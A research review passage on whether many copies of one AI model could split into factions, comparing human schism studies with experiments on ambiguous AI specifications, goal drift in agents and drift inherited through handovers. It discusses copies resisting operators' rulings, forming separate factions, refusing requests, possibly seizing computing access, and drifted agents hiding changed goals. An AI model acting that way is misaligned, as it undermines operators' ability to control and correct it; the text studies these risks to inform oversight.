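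Sani had by then revised the model, in *When subgroups secede* (2005), to include emotion and attachment to the group. People who believed the group's identity had been subverted tended to feel dejected and agitated, and to identify less with the group. Mazzuca's *Leave or Remain?* lists a sense of subversion, a loss of entitativity (the sense that the group is a single unit), and a conflict between majority and minority factions as the revised model's three conditions for schism. Mazzuca objects that these conditions don't determine which members leave, because the same cause may lead one member to leave and not another. In Mazzuca's experiment, contempt for the majority, but not anger, led people to want to leave, because it made them disengage psychologically from the group.

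Commitment to a cause can also lead people to leave their group. *A Motivational Analysis of Group Schisms* (2017) reports six studies on support for leaving a moderate group to join a more extreme one. People who were more committed to the goal were more willing to split. Identifying with the parent group made people less willing, and commitment had a weaker effect when the parent group seemed open to compromise.

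These results complicate the argument from goal-content integrity that strong commitment to a common goal keeps copies together. Among people, loyalty to the goal is separate from loyalty to the group, and the two can conflict. A developer who trained copies to care intensely about the valley, without also training them to value working with one another, would reproduce the combination that made people most ready to leave.

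Bliuc, Hamilton and Muntele (2024), in *Diversity, dissent, and fragmentation in the #MeToo movement*, argue that a dispute can divide a group without concerning its identity, because members can disagree about methods while agreeing on what the group stands for. They surveyed 363 people in Australia and 135 in Romania about the movement against sexual violence and harassment. The attitudes that predicted support for changing society differed from those that predicted support for punishing perpetrators. This is weak evidence of division, because one person can support both, and the surveys measured support for kinds of action rather than any wish to leave. Two copies that disagree about whether to flood the fields or dig a ditch also have a dispute about methods, which could become a dispute about identity if either decides that the other's method betrays the objective.

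### The end of the Italian Communist Party

On 12 November 1989, three days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, Achille Occhetto, the secretary of the Italian Communist Party, proposed to transform the party. *Mourning the demise of the Italian Communist Party* recounts that the party dissolved in 1991 and the Democratic Party of the Left took its place. Members who rejected the change founded a new Communist party, Rifondazione Comunista.

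Sani and Reicher interviewed 26 members of the two successor parties. The two sides disagreed about what the old party had been, but each described its own faction as faithful to the party's true identity and the other as a departure from it. Both had plenty to cite from the party's seventy years of speeches and policies.

The interviews took place after the split, when members of both parties had reasons to justify their choice, so they are better evidence of how people defend a schism than of what causes one. *Italian Communism in Crisis* (Eubank, Gangopadahay and Weinberg, 1996) provides evidence about behaviour, using data from two rounds of local party congresses. Members could stay loyal, speak for or against Occhetto's proposal, or leave. Hardline communists left and joined the refounded party.

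The far right soon split in a similar way. In 1995 the Italian Social Movement dissolved itself at a congress in Fiuggi. Most members joined its successor, Alleanza Nazionale, while a minority founded two more extreme parties (Catellani, Milesi and Crescentini, 2006, *One root, different branches*). *In the name of Mussolini* (Sani and Pugliese, 2008) applied the model to this split and again found that members who thought the change subverted the group's identity identified less with the group.

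In both Italian cases, the majority had changed its position, so the people who broke away could say that they had kept the original one. The same could happen among copies if joint drift led 950 of the thousand to read "valley" as "farms". The other 50, which still had the original reading, would disagree with nearly everyone and help mainly one another, so they would count as the faction by any test of agreement and cooperation. An operator who reset them to restore unity would remove the only copies that had not drifted.

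### What turns a disagreement into a split

Most disputes inside groups don't end in a split. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, review decades of research on social movements and conclude that infighting may help hold a movement together by letting activists work out what they stand for. They also describe a split that outlasted its cause. In the early years of the National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, conservative members from Ohio left over its decision to support abortion rights. They formed the Women's Equity Action League, which came to support abortion rights itself a few years later.

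Strictness seems to make splits more likely. Ghaziani and Kretschmer cite a theory from the 1960s that organisations produce more factions if they put newcomers through a long trial, demand obedience to strict principles and discourage outside interests, because members who develop a second loyalty have to choose between the two. Organisations that have relaxed rules for joining and let members belong to other groups produce fewer factions, according to the theory.

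After conflict, groups often split along the boundaries of existing subgroups. *From fault line to group fission* (Hart and Van Vugt, 2006) reports three experiments that support this, one with an imagined scenario and two with small groups doing tasks in a laboratory.

Dissenters also need contacts and somewhere to go. A change in policy on clergy sexuality was a major trigger when conservatives left two large American denominations, one Presbyterian and one Lutheran. Religion Watch (2014) reports that networks of conservative clergy linked those who had already left with those still thinking about it, and that denominations that suited them better were available. Property can discourage people from leaving or give them something to fight over. Pew Research Center notes that legal battles between a congregation and its denomination can involve the building, the funds and the right to use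 the church's name.

*Why Do Rebels Split?* argues that factions form in centralised rebel groups when leaders shut junior members out of senior decision-making bodies. Juniors who want influence must then choose whether to stay or leave.

### The causes of schism compared with the situation of copies

Some of these causes exist among copies from the start. Others depend on choices that operators make, often for reasons unrelated to unity.

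| Cause of schism | Among people | Among AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Larger denominations split more often | Has a counterpart: more copies mean more holders of any rare reading |
| Recent consolidation | Members resist a new central authority | Operators could create one by imposing a single ruling on copies with settled practices |
| Social divisions | Groups break along existing lines | Absent at first; operators create them by giving copies different jobs and files |
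| Leaders who gain from a split | Ambitious members win posts and followers | Absent by default; operators could create one by giving coordinating copies budgets or a say over new copies |
| No means of dissent | Members who feel unheard are readier to leave | Operators decide whether copies can object and whether anyone answers |
| Contested identity | Each side claims the true purpose | Has a counterpart whenever the objective is ambiguous |
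| Control of property and careers | Determines what leavers lose or take with them | Mostly lacking: copies own nothing and have no careers, though access to machines and shared notes can play a similar part |

Sutton and Chaves offered two explanations for the effect of size. A third is that a larger population is more likely to contain enough copies with the same unusual reading to start a separate programme, even if every copy is equally likely to adopt that reading. Suppose each copy has an independent 0.5% chance of adopting a particular rare reading, and five such copies are enough to start a programme. The chance of having at least five is about 1 in 6,000 in a population of 100, and 56% in a population of 1,000. The copies would still have to find one another, which a shared message board would make easy.

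Consolidation is a risk mainly for copies that have already settled into their work. *Sources of Schism* in First Things, summarising Sutton and Chaves, warns that enforcing uniformity may be "the quickest way to destroy whatever unity already exists". An authority that let its offices interpret the order for a year, and then announced that farms come first everywhere, would be acting rather like the Methodist General Conference of 1844. By then, the marsh office would have its own notes, plans and habits of cooperation. If the authority instead started fresh copies under the new ruling, none of them would remember the earlier arrangement, whereas Methodists take at least a generation to forget one.

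Operators can change the row on dissent most easily, but the human evidence on how to do so is mixed. A public forum for objections would let a worried copy discover that others agree with it, which made people less inclined to leave in the Facebook experiment. It would also help objectors organise, as petitions and committees helped the Methodist abolitionists. A private channel to the operators would avoid helping them organise, but each copy would remain unaware that others share its concern. With either channel, operators would at least learn early about a disputed reading of the objective, provided the copies used it honestly.

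The comparison is weakest on property. A congregation that leaves can meet in a school hall, but a copy that leaves needs a computer powerful enough to run it, and usually permission to use one. Without these, marsh copies could still form a faction inside the authority's own system by keeping separate notes or refusing requests from the lease office. But they couldn't set up their own valley programme unless somebody gave them access to computers or they found a way to take it.

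### Identical beginnings and resets

One objection applies to every cause in the table. The people in these studies already differed before their disputes began. The Italian communists had joined the party in different decades and for different reasons, and nobody could restore them to how they were when they joined. Copies start with the same weights and the same objective, and an operator can replace any of them with a fresh one. Resentment of a merger may have lasted 80 years among some Methodists, but a copy would lose such resentment once somebody deleted its notes. On this view, human schisms show what happens among people with deep and permanent differences, so they provide very little evidence about copies, which start with none.

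Many of the psychological findings also concern feelings, such as dejection and contempt, which copies may not have. This part of the objection is easier to answer. A copy that thinks a new rule reverses its objective has a reason to resist even without feelings, because complying would mean less marsh.

A defender of the analogy can reply to the main objection that schism needs only different readings of the purpose and a way for those who agree to organise, and that neither requires members to have differed at the start. A group doesn't need a long history either. In another experiment covered by the 2023 review, 124 people joined groups that researchers had just formed around a belief in equal shares. Some then read a message in which their group's leader said he would divide a reward unequally, while others read that he would share it equally. Those whose leader planned to divide it unequally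 were less willing to keep working with the group, especially if the other members accepted the decision. Because the participants brought their own values to the laboratory, the experiment supports only the claim about history.

Resetting copies may also fail to end a division. If the authority resets a lease copy and sends the fresh one back to the same office, with the same files and the same local summary of the order, the fresh copy may well read the order the same way. Turnover in a human office has a similar result when new employees learn the job from the old paperwork. To end the division, the authority would have to change the paperwork too, or reset the copies before they settle on that reading. Operators will also be tempted to avoid resetting their most experienced copies, including those with the most settled views.

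The reply shows that copies could split but not how often they would, and identical weights affect more than the starting point. In Sani's model, a group divides because its members disagree about whether a change subverts its identity. People disagree about this partly because they have led different lives. A thousand copies of one model, reading the same new rule, would be more likely to judge it alike. They might all accept it as a detail, or all oppose the authority at once because they saw the rule as a betrayal of the objective. For factions to form, the copies' separate files and histories would have to affect their judgment more than their shared weights did, so that copies in the marsh office and the lease office understood the same words differently.

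## Experiments on reading the same written principles

How far copies with separate files and histories can diverge depends partly on how much the wording of their objective leaves open to interpretation. Several AI developers train their models on long documents, called specifications or constitutions, that describe how the models should behave. Researchers have measured how consistently models apply these documents, but most of the experiments compare different models, which have different weights. Disagreement between different models suggests that a text is ambiguous, but copies of one model might still all interpret it the same way. Experiments in which the same model gives conflicting interpretations are therefore more informative about copies.

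### Principles set against each other

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations in which a model can't honour every principle at once. They started from 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", that earlier researchers had identified in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write a user request that put each pair in tension. They also produced versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the two values. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling the company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs. After filtering, more than 410,000 requests remained, and the main analysis used a varied subset of about 300,000.

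Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer's stance on each of the two values in the request, from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favour). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement on that request. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000. Because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult, these counts don't indicate how often models disagree in ordinary use.

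To test whether the text was at fault, Zhang and colleagues had three judge models read all of OpenAI's published specification and decide whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. A majority of the judges found that all five models had failed to comply on 0.7% of the requests they had answered similarly, and on 9.7% of those where they had disagreed most. Some of these cases involved principles that contradict each other. For example, models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions, but the specification also restricts dangerous information. Refusing a possibly legitimate research question violates the first principle, but answering it may violate the second.

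The judges also disagreed with one another. Each pair gave the same verdict on between 68% and 77% of 5,000 answers, with an average of 72%, but they would have agreed on many of these by chance. The judges found fault with about 40% of answers on average, and judges who did so at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. The actual average was 20 points above that, out of a possible 48. This ratio, 0.42, is called Fleiss' kappa, and statisticians usually describe such a value as moderate agreement.

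In one disputed case, a parent wanted a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change. The OpenAI model wrote an outline without them and said nothing false. One judge accepted this, but another said that deliberately omitting well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked the disputes and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the principles, not carelessness.

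These disagreements are all between different models. Even the five OpenAI models, which share a specification, have different weights. The disagreement score also uses only one answer from each model, so it can't distinguish a model's consistent interpretation from random variation in sampling.

### Asking one model twice

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, gave six models short written principles and pairs of responses, and asked which response each principle favoured, if it applied at all. When two different models both thought a principle applied, they chose the same response about 72% of the time. When one model repeated the task, its choices matched 80.5% of the time. The disagreement rate was therefore about 28% between different models and 19.5% between two runs of one model, so inconsistency within a single model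 could account for most of the disagreement between models.

If these rates held in the valley, about one in five pairs of copies would disagree about which of two plans fit the order better. Sampling alone could produce this dispersion without any lasting groups.

Self-agreement also depends heavily on the task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% self-agreement for one model at a temperature of 1. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the most reliable model on one benchmark gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models scored responses three times against a fixed rubric. One gave the same score each time for 97.3% of responses and the other for 92.3%. The more consistent model agreed less well with human raters, so copies can agree almost perfectly and still share a mistake.

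A list of principles also rarely explains how to combine them. Clifford and colleagues had a model read the whole list and choose a response, then compared its choices with those of a simple majority vote of the separate principles. The two methods picked the same response only 73% of the time. Two copies could agree on what each principle means and still weigh the principles differently.

### Interpretive rules and rewritten text

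Judges can also read the same statute differently, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests two remedies from law on AI models. Five open-weight models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the majority in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations.

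The first remedy that He and colleagues tested was to give all the judges the same strategy for interpreting the rules. They wrote twelve strategies based on legal doctrines, including a narrow reading that stays close to the words and a broad one that follows their purpose, and tried them on the five rules that had divided the judges most. A shared strategy usually reduced disagreement, which was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy. The size of the reduction depended on the rule, and only a few strategies worked for the rule about humanity's benefit.

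Without guidance, all five models tended to read the rules broadly, although this tendency varied by rule. Copies of one model would have the same default, so their readings should stay similar until someone gives them different instructions.

The second remedy, rewriting the rules, involved an experiment that comes much closer to a population of copies. He and colleagues used a single judge model and gave it each of the twelve strategies in turn. The twelve interpreters therefore had identical weights and an identical rule, and differed only in their instructions for reading it. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

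*D* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict *y*. A unanimous verdict scores 0 and an even split scores 1. If eleven interpreters agree and one dissents, the score is about 0.41.

A second model then proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected versions that lowered the average entropy. They tested the results on 5,000 conversations that had played no part in the rewriting. Three of the five rules show the pattern:

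| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "Respect" everyone's privacy and other rights | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |

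Small changes of wording thus removed most of the disagreement among interpreters with the same weights. Clifford and colleagues tested different models, and rewriting the principles raised the models' agreement on which response a principle favoured only from 72.2% to 73.0%. The experiments used different texts and methods, but one plausible reason for the gap is that wording tuned to one model doesn't suit another. An operator whose copies all run on the same weights would not have that problem.

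### One rule with two readings

The rule to "discourage and oppose" torture is ambiguous in a way that a rewrite can settle. Suppose a user asks how the rack worked, and a copy replies with a neutral description of the device. The description breaks the rule if every response must speak against torture, but complies if the rule only forbids supporting torture. The first reading fits the verbs, while the second avoids the absurd result that a pasta recipe breaks the rule because it doesn't mention torture.

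Under the revised wording, both readers should accept the description, since the description neither promotes nor condones anything. But the revision produces this agreement by adopting the second reading. If the people who wrote the rule wanted models to speak out against cruelty, the copies now agree on a reading their developers didn't intend. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches the rule-maker's intent.

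The new wording also has uncertain cases. If a user asks for a story narrated by a torturer who is proud of the job, one copy may decide that the story condones torture because nothing in it contradicts the narrator. Another may decide that portraying approval is different from expressing it. The developer could add a sentence saying that a character's approval doesn't count. That would settle the case of the story, but copies could still disagree about a recruitment leaflet that the user says a character wrote.

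Each addition to the written principles narrows the remaining dispute, and often that will be good enough. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed definitions reduced disagreement between different models by a factor of up to 57. Most of the remaining disputes arose where more than one provision applied and the text didn't specify what to assume about the user's intent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that rules can't settle how they themselves should be interpreted, and proposes supplementing them with human decisions on a wide range of cases.

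The river authority could add "where wildlife and farming conflict, put wildlife first" to its order. This would settle who gets the lower fields, but not whether to flood this spring's nests to create a larger marsh later, because either choice protects some wildlife at the expense of other wildlife. Someone would still have to rule on that, as a central interpreter would.

### One model in different languages

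The clearest test of whether different inputs produce lasting differences in one set of weights comes from work on translation. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, gave tool-using agents the same tasks in 41 languages and compared the steps they took. The agents could call five tools, including one for searching and one for translating. The researchers scored the similarity of two sequences of calls as

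*S* = 2*M* / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

where *M* is the number of matching steps and |*A*| and |*B*| are the lengths of the sequences. For example, "translate, search, finish" and "search, finish" have two steps in common out of five in total, so they score 0.8.

Two runs of one model can differ even in the same language, so Mukherjee and colleagues ran everything twice. At a temperature of zero, repeat runs in one language had an average similarity of 0.84 across four large models, while runs in different languages averaged 0.61. The gap due to language was therefore 0.23 (0.21 after adjusting for sequence length). At a temperature of 0.5 the gap was only 0.10, but similarity across languages had hardly changed. The gap shrank because random sampling made the repeat runs less alike, which obscured the effect of language.

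Each of the four models kept 71–73% of its self-agreement when the language changed. This share is inflated because there are only five tools, so even sequences for unrelated tasks have a similarity of about 0.56. Correcting for this reduces the share roughly fivefold.

Much of the difference arose because the models translated other languages into English before working on the task. Two of the models complied less than 1% of the time when Mukherjee and colleagues told them to reason in the task's own language. A difference that comes from the input can therefore persist despite a direct instruction, even though every run uses the same weights.

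These results concern disagreement within one model about method, not purpose. Two copies that take different steps may be trying to reach the same answer.

### Text that passes from copy to copy

Copies that work for months rely on summaries, often written by an earlier copy, instead of rereading every document. The wording can change with each new summary. Researchers study this with transmission chains, which resemble the game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that texts in such chains drift towards what it calls attractors, such as a typical level of positivity. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that adding more models or languages to a chain often increases the distortion.

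In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) built chains from copies of a single model. Each copy received a message and passed the important parts to the next, for 100 steps. The researchers ran 100 chains from each starting text. One of these texts, a 195-word news article, contained 26 trackable details. On average 8.8 survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted longest, while quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear. In a second experiment, texts that began with different degrees of certainty all moved towards the same moderate confidence.

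There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a proof by Griffiths and Kalish (2007) about chains of learners who use Bayes' rule, each learning only from the previous learner's output. In the long run, the chain's output reflects the learners' initial expectations and not the original evidence.

Suppose a note in the valley says which interest comes first. At each handoff there is a 10% chance that its meaning gets lost, in which case the next copy follows the model's own leaning, with a 55% chance of choosing wildlife. If the first note favoured wildlife, the chance that the note still does after *n* handoffs is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.9ⁿ. If the first note favoured the farms, the chance that the latest one favours wildlife is 0.55 − 0.55 × 0.9ⁿ. After 20 handoffs the two chances are about 60% and 48%, and after 50 they are both about 55%.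 Two offices that started with opposite notes would no longer differ as groups, although individual copies in both would still disagree. (The figures are invented.)

Rewriting can also push texts in one direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared revisions of the same essays by people and by three models. The people changed the meaning slightly and in various directions, while all three models changed it more and in a common direction. Copies that shared such a tendency would drift together.

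Many agents use compaction, in which software replaces a long context with a summary when the window fills up. These summaries omit some kinds of instructions much more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of the constraints users had given. It lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. A copy in the valley would probably remember to plan an embankment but might forget which meadow it must not touch.

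Operators can protect some of the text by reloading the original. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent rereads its system prompt and main rules file from disk after each compaction. It reloads rules that apply only to certain folders when it next opens a matching file. Copies working in different folders may therefore have different rules in their context, even if they all still have the main order word for word.

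The newest of these experiments, Liu's *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), separates the effects of changing the agent, shortening the text and summarising repeatedly. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents with the same weights each played one round and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain of agents, where the eighth agent typically did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

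A fresh agent with the complete record did about as well as one that had played all the rounds, so replacing the agent caused no clear loss. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. In the ten games where each model had lost the most, letting the writer see the full record recovered 70% of the loss for one model and 82% for the other, with notes of the same length. Asking for a better-organised note made little difference.

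Mistakes also tended to persist. For the same two models, the next note repeated a false statement about the rules 60% and 49% of the time and corrected it 16% and 20% of the time. Liu's notes described how a game worked, but a misreading of an objective could pass down a chain of copies in the same way. Liu recommends writing every summary from the original record. In the valley, this would keep each office's notes accurate, but the marsh office and the lease office would still be working from different records.

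## Experiments on single agents: how far copies drift, and whether they drift alike

An agent can follow its instructions less and less as it works, even when the full instructions are still in its context. Researchers call this goal drift. They have measured it mostly in agents that work alone, so they know more about how far one agent drifts than about whether many copies of it would drift the same way.

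### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the model one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. In each round it received new prices and could buy or sell shares. Some shares served its goal and others served a competing one, such as profit. Emails and news articles then pushed the model towards the competing goal. An email might argue that the fund could help pensioners by caring less about emissions, but no message told the model to change its goal.

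The drift score compares each run under pressure with a run in which nobody applied any. If, without pressure, the model puts 80% of its budget into shares that serve its goal, and under pressure it puts in 60%, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged this over 20 pairs of runs.

When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had the worst scores in the profit version. Drift fell sharply when the instructions also told the model to pursue only its goal and ignore the other one.

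The models drifted in both directions, so they weren't simply returning to a favourite goal. But they drifted further from the profit goal than from the low-emissions goal, and Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the wording of the messages or a preference in the models caused this. The cause matters because a preference in the weights would pull all copies the same way.

In a harder test, the model was instructed to pursue profit as a means to its real goal, then switch back unprompted once the fund had grown large enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Models were generally worse at selling the shares they had bought in the profit phase than at choosing new ones. In the valley, a copy that had leased out the lower fields for a season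 to pay for the marsh might stop signing new leases but let the old ones continue.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the profit phase with one long message repeating a single token, so context length was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the model's past actions with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of sentences. This suggests that the models were pattern-matching, or continuing whatever kind of behaviour their context already contained. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence "only suggestive". If they are right, a copy's past actions influence it much as an extra instruction would.

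When asked at the end to state their goal, the models with higher drift scores were also more likely to name the wrong one. An operator could have identified the drifted agents by asking them this question, if the agents had no reason to hide the change.

### Drift that passes to the next agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025. All the newer models stayed at or near zero drift through 30 rounds of the same kind of pressure. Only GPT-4o-mini, which they included for comparison, still drifted.

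GPT-4o-mini then ran the fund for 30 rounds and drifted, and each newer model took over with that history in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been robust on their own, now generally moved further from the goal. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. When the handover followed a long goal-switching phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten rounds. Several of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell what their predecessor had bought.

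Drift could pass from copy to copy this way, even through a reset. A fresh lease copy that receives its predecessor's complete record starts with the original order and also with months of decisions that favour the farms, and it may continue the pattern. Liu's remedy for lost information, letting the writer of each note see the full record, could make this worse when the record contains bad decisions as well as facts.

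What happens to the population would depend on which copies receive which history. If the authority gave one drifted history to every new copy, they would probably drift together. If each office passed its history only to its own successors, the differences between offices could persist through any number of resets. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring the contexts of agents that share a long task, but they tested one successor at a time, using a history from a single run of a weaker model. A copy would instead inherit its history from another copy of the same model.

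Another of their experiments comes closer to that case, because each model continued from its own history. After 15 rounds of pursuing profit, the researchers changed the goal in the model's original instructions to low emissions, without sending any message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. If an authority rewrote its order in the valley but left every copy's history in place, some models might keep pursuing the old goal.

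In nearly all of these runs, the model followed one goal completely instead of mixing the two. If copies of one model were close to the tipping point between the goals, some would follow each goal and few would mix them. Their distribution would then have two peaks, unlike the single bell curve that many small random steps produce. But most models in the experiment were consistent, so their copies would have made the same mistake.

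Inherited drift was weaker in a second setting, a simulated emergency room. The model had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pressured it to prioritize by medical need instead. Most newer models recovered after taking over a queue that had already drifted from the insurance rule, and only Qwen3-235B continued to deviate noticeably in both kinds of handover. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may explain the difference. They ran each experiment only five times here, compared with ten in the trading simulation.

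The successors also varied considerably from run to run, even with the same model and predecessor. Part of this variation came from differences in the available shares and the exact messages, so it can't show how far copies would differ if everything they read were identical.

### How soon identical runs separate

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, held the task fixed. They had agents repair real software faults, using three models, two sets of surrounding tools and two temperature settings. Each of the twelve combinations attempted 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 runs in all.

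Runs of the model DeepSWE-preview typically first differed at token 5 at its usual temperature, and at token 56 at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 9 and 32. Setting the temperature to zero therefore delayed the separation by a few dozen tokens in runs that were far longer.

A small difference between runs could decide whether a repair worked. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a fault in Django, a toolkit for building websites. It then wrote a plan to search for a particular piece of code in one run, and a plan to check the source code more generally in the other. The narrow search led to a repair in the wrong place, which broke the program, while the wider one led to a correct repair.

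These runs used different methods for the same purpose, so they are evidence of dispersion and not of changing goals. They were also less independent than their wording suggests, because the copies tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. With one set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every attempt on every task had the same independent chance of success, five attempts would all succeed on about 0.5% of tasks, and at least one would succeed on about 88%. If the copies always succeeded and failed together, both figures would be 34.4%. The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%.

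Copies can diverge more over longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a loop and rarely recovers. These collapses have no clear link to the context window filling up. A population like this would contain many copies that work well and a few that are badly broken, which is a different problem from one in which every copy has drifted slightly. The broken copies would also be poorly equipped to act as a faction, since they can hardly manage their own task.

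### Beliefs within one model

Copies may word their plans differently and still expect the same things to happen. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests how far it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a model, using medical screening, a game of hidden identities called Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder asked each model about the same case in 16 ways, including asking directly for a probability and offering a bet. For the most capable models, a single number representing the model's belief predicted most of the answers well.

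They then tested whether that belief belongs to the model or to the individual instance, meaning one copy with its own context. They had a model reason about a case several times from the same starting text, and after each piece of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

A valley example shows what a half means. Two copies read the same files on the old bank upstream. One reasons its way to an average estimate of 50% that the bank will hold, and the other to an average of 70%. If each copy's answers then vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the variance between the copies is 10² = 100 and the variance within each is also 100, so reasoning explains half of the total. With the payoffs assumed earlier, where flooding is the better plan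 only above 60%, the copies would usually choose opposite plans. Different files had produced the same disagreement before, but here the copies have read exactly the same ones. (The figures are invented.)

Because the half is a share, it doesn't show how large the disagreement was. Smolin and Wilder found that answers from one instance still helped to predict the decisions of another instance of the same model, but answers from the same instance predicted them better, sometimes much better. So copies hold broadly similar beliefs, but each forms its own version of them while thinking. The researchers compared instances of only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, just after the instances had finished reasoning, so they didn't test whether the differences grow over months of work.

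### Twins with different histories

Cochinescu (2026) set out to answer that question directly in *Entropy in Conversational AI*, using a program built around a language model. The program stores an agent's style and interests as a short list of numbers. Each turn, it offers the agent more material than the agent can take in, selects items that resemble the agent's current interests without repeating recent ones, and shifts the numbers towards those items. Small early differences should therefore reinforce themselves. Cochinescu started pairs of twin agents with identical numbers, gave each twin different material, and compared their writing style with that of twins given the same material.

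The twins diverged only in a synthetic test that replaced the language model with an artificial text generator. There, twins with different histories ended up 1.87 times as far apart as twins with the same history, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.85 to 5.07, which includes 1 (no effect). With a real model of 1.5 billion weights and 16 pairs of twins, the extra distance was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.019. Cochinescu concludes that the experiment did not establish any separation.

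The model received only the current prompt and a brief instruction about style and interests, not the earlier conversation. The experiment therefore left out the main way an ordinary agent's past affects it, so the result isn't evidence that history doesn't matter.

The effect looks large when agents can read their past. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of fifty agents, each with a memory and a persona, which is a written description of its character. The researchers gave some agents another agent's memory but kept their personas the same. Across twenty pairs, the new memory moved an agent's results on personality tests about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Swapping the persona instead had a slightly smaller effect.

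Donors in that society wrote their own memories, so each memory partly recorded its donor's persona. The tests also measured personality rather than loyalty to an objective, and the agents had no assigned goal. Still, the result supports the assumption that swapping two copies' files would also swap much of their leanings.

### What a thousand copies are worth

Copies with the same weights have much in common, and no amount of sampling removes it. Ferreira compares them to voltmeters of the same model. Averaging many readings cancels the random noise but not a calibration error that every meter shares. Correlation measures how much of the error is shared, from 0 if one copy's error does not help predict another's to 1 if they always err together.

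Let each of *N* copies have an error with variance *σ*², and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average is

*σ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*.

For *n* independent copies it would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent copies that would be equally informative:

*n* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) traces this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965 for use in surveys. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.2, it gives 1,000/200.8, or about five. Adding more copies would barely raise *n*, because it can never exceed 1/*r*, which is five in this case.

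| Correlation between two copies | Worth of 10 copies | Worth of 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
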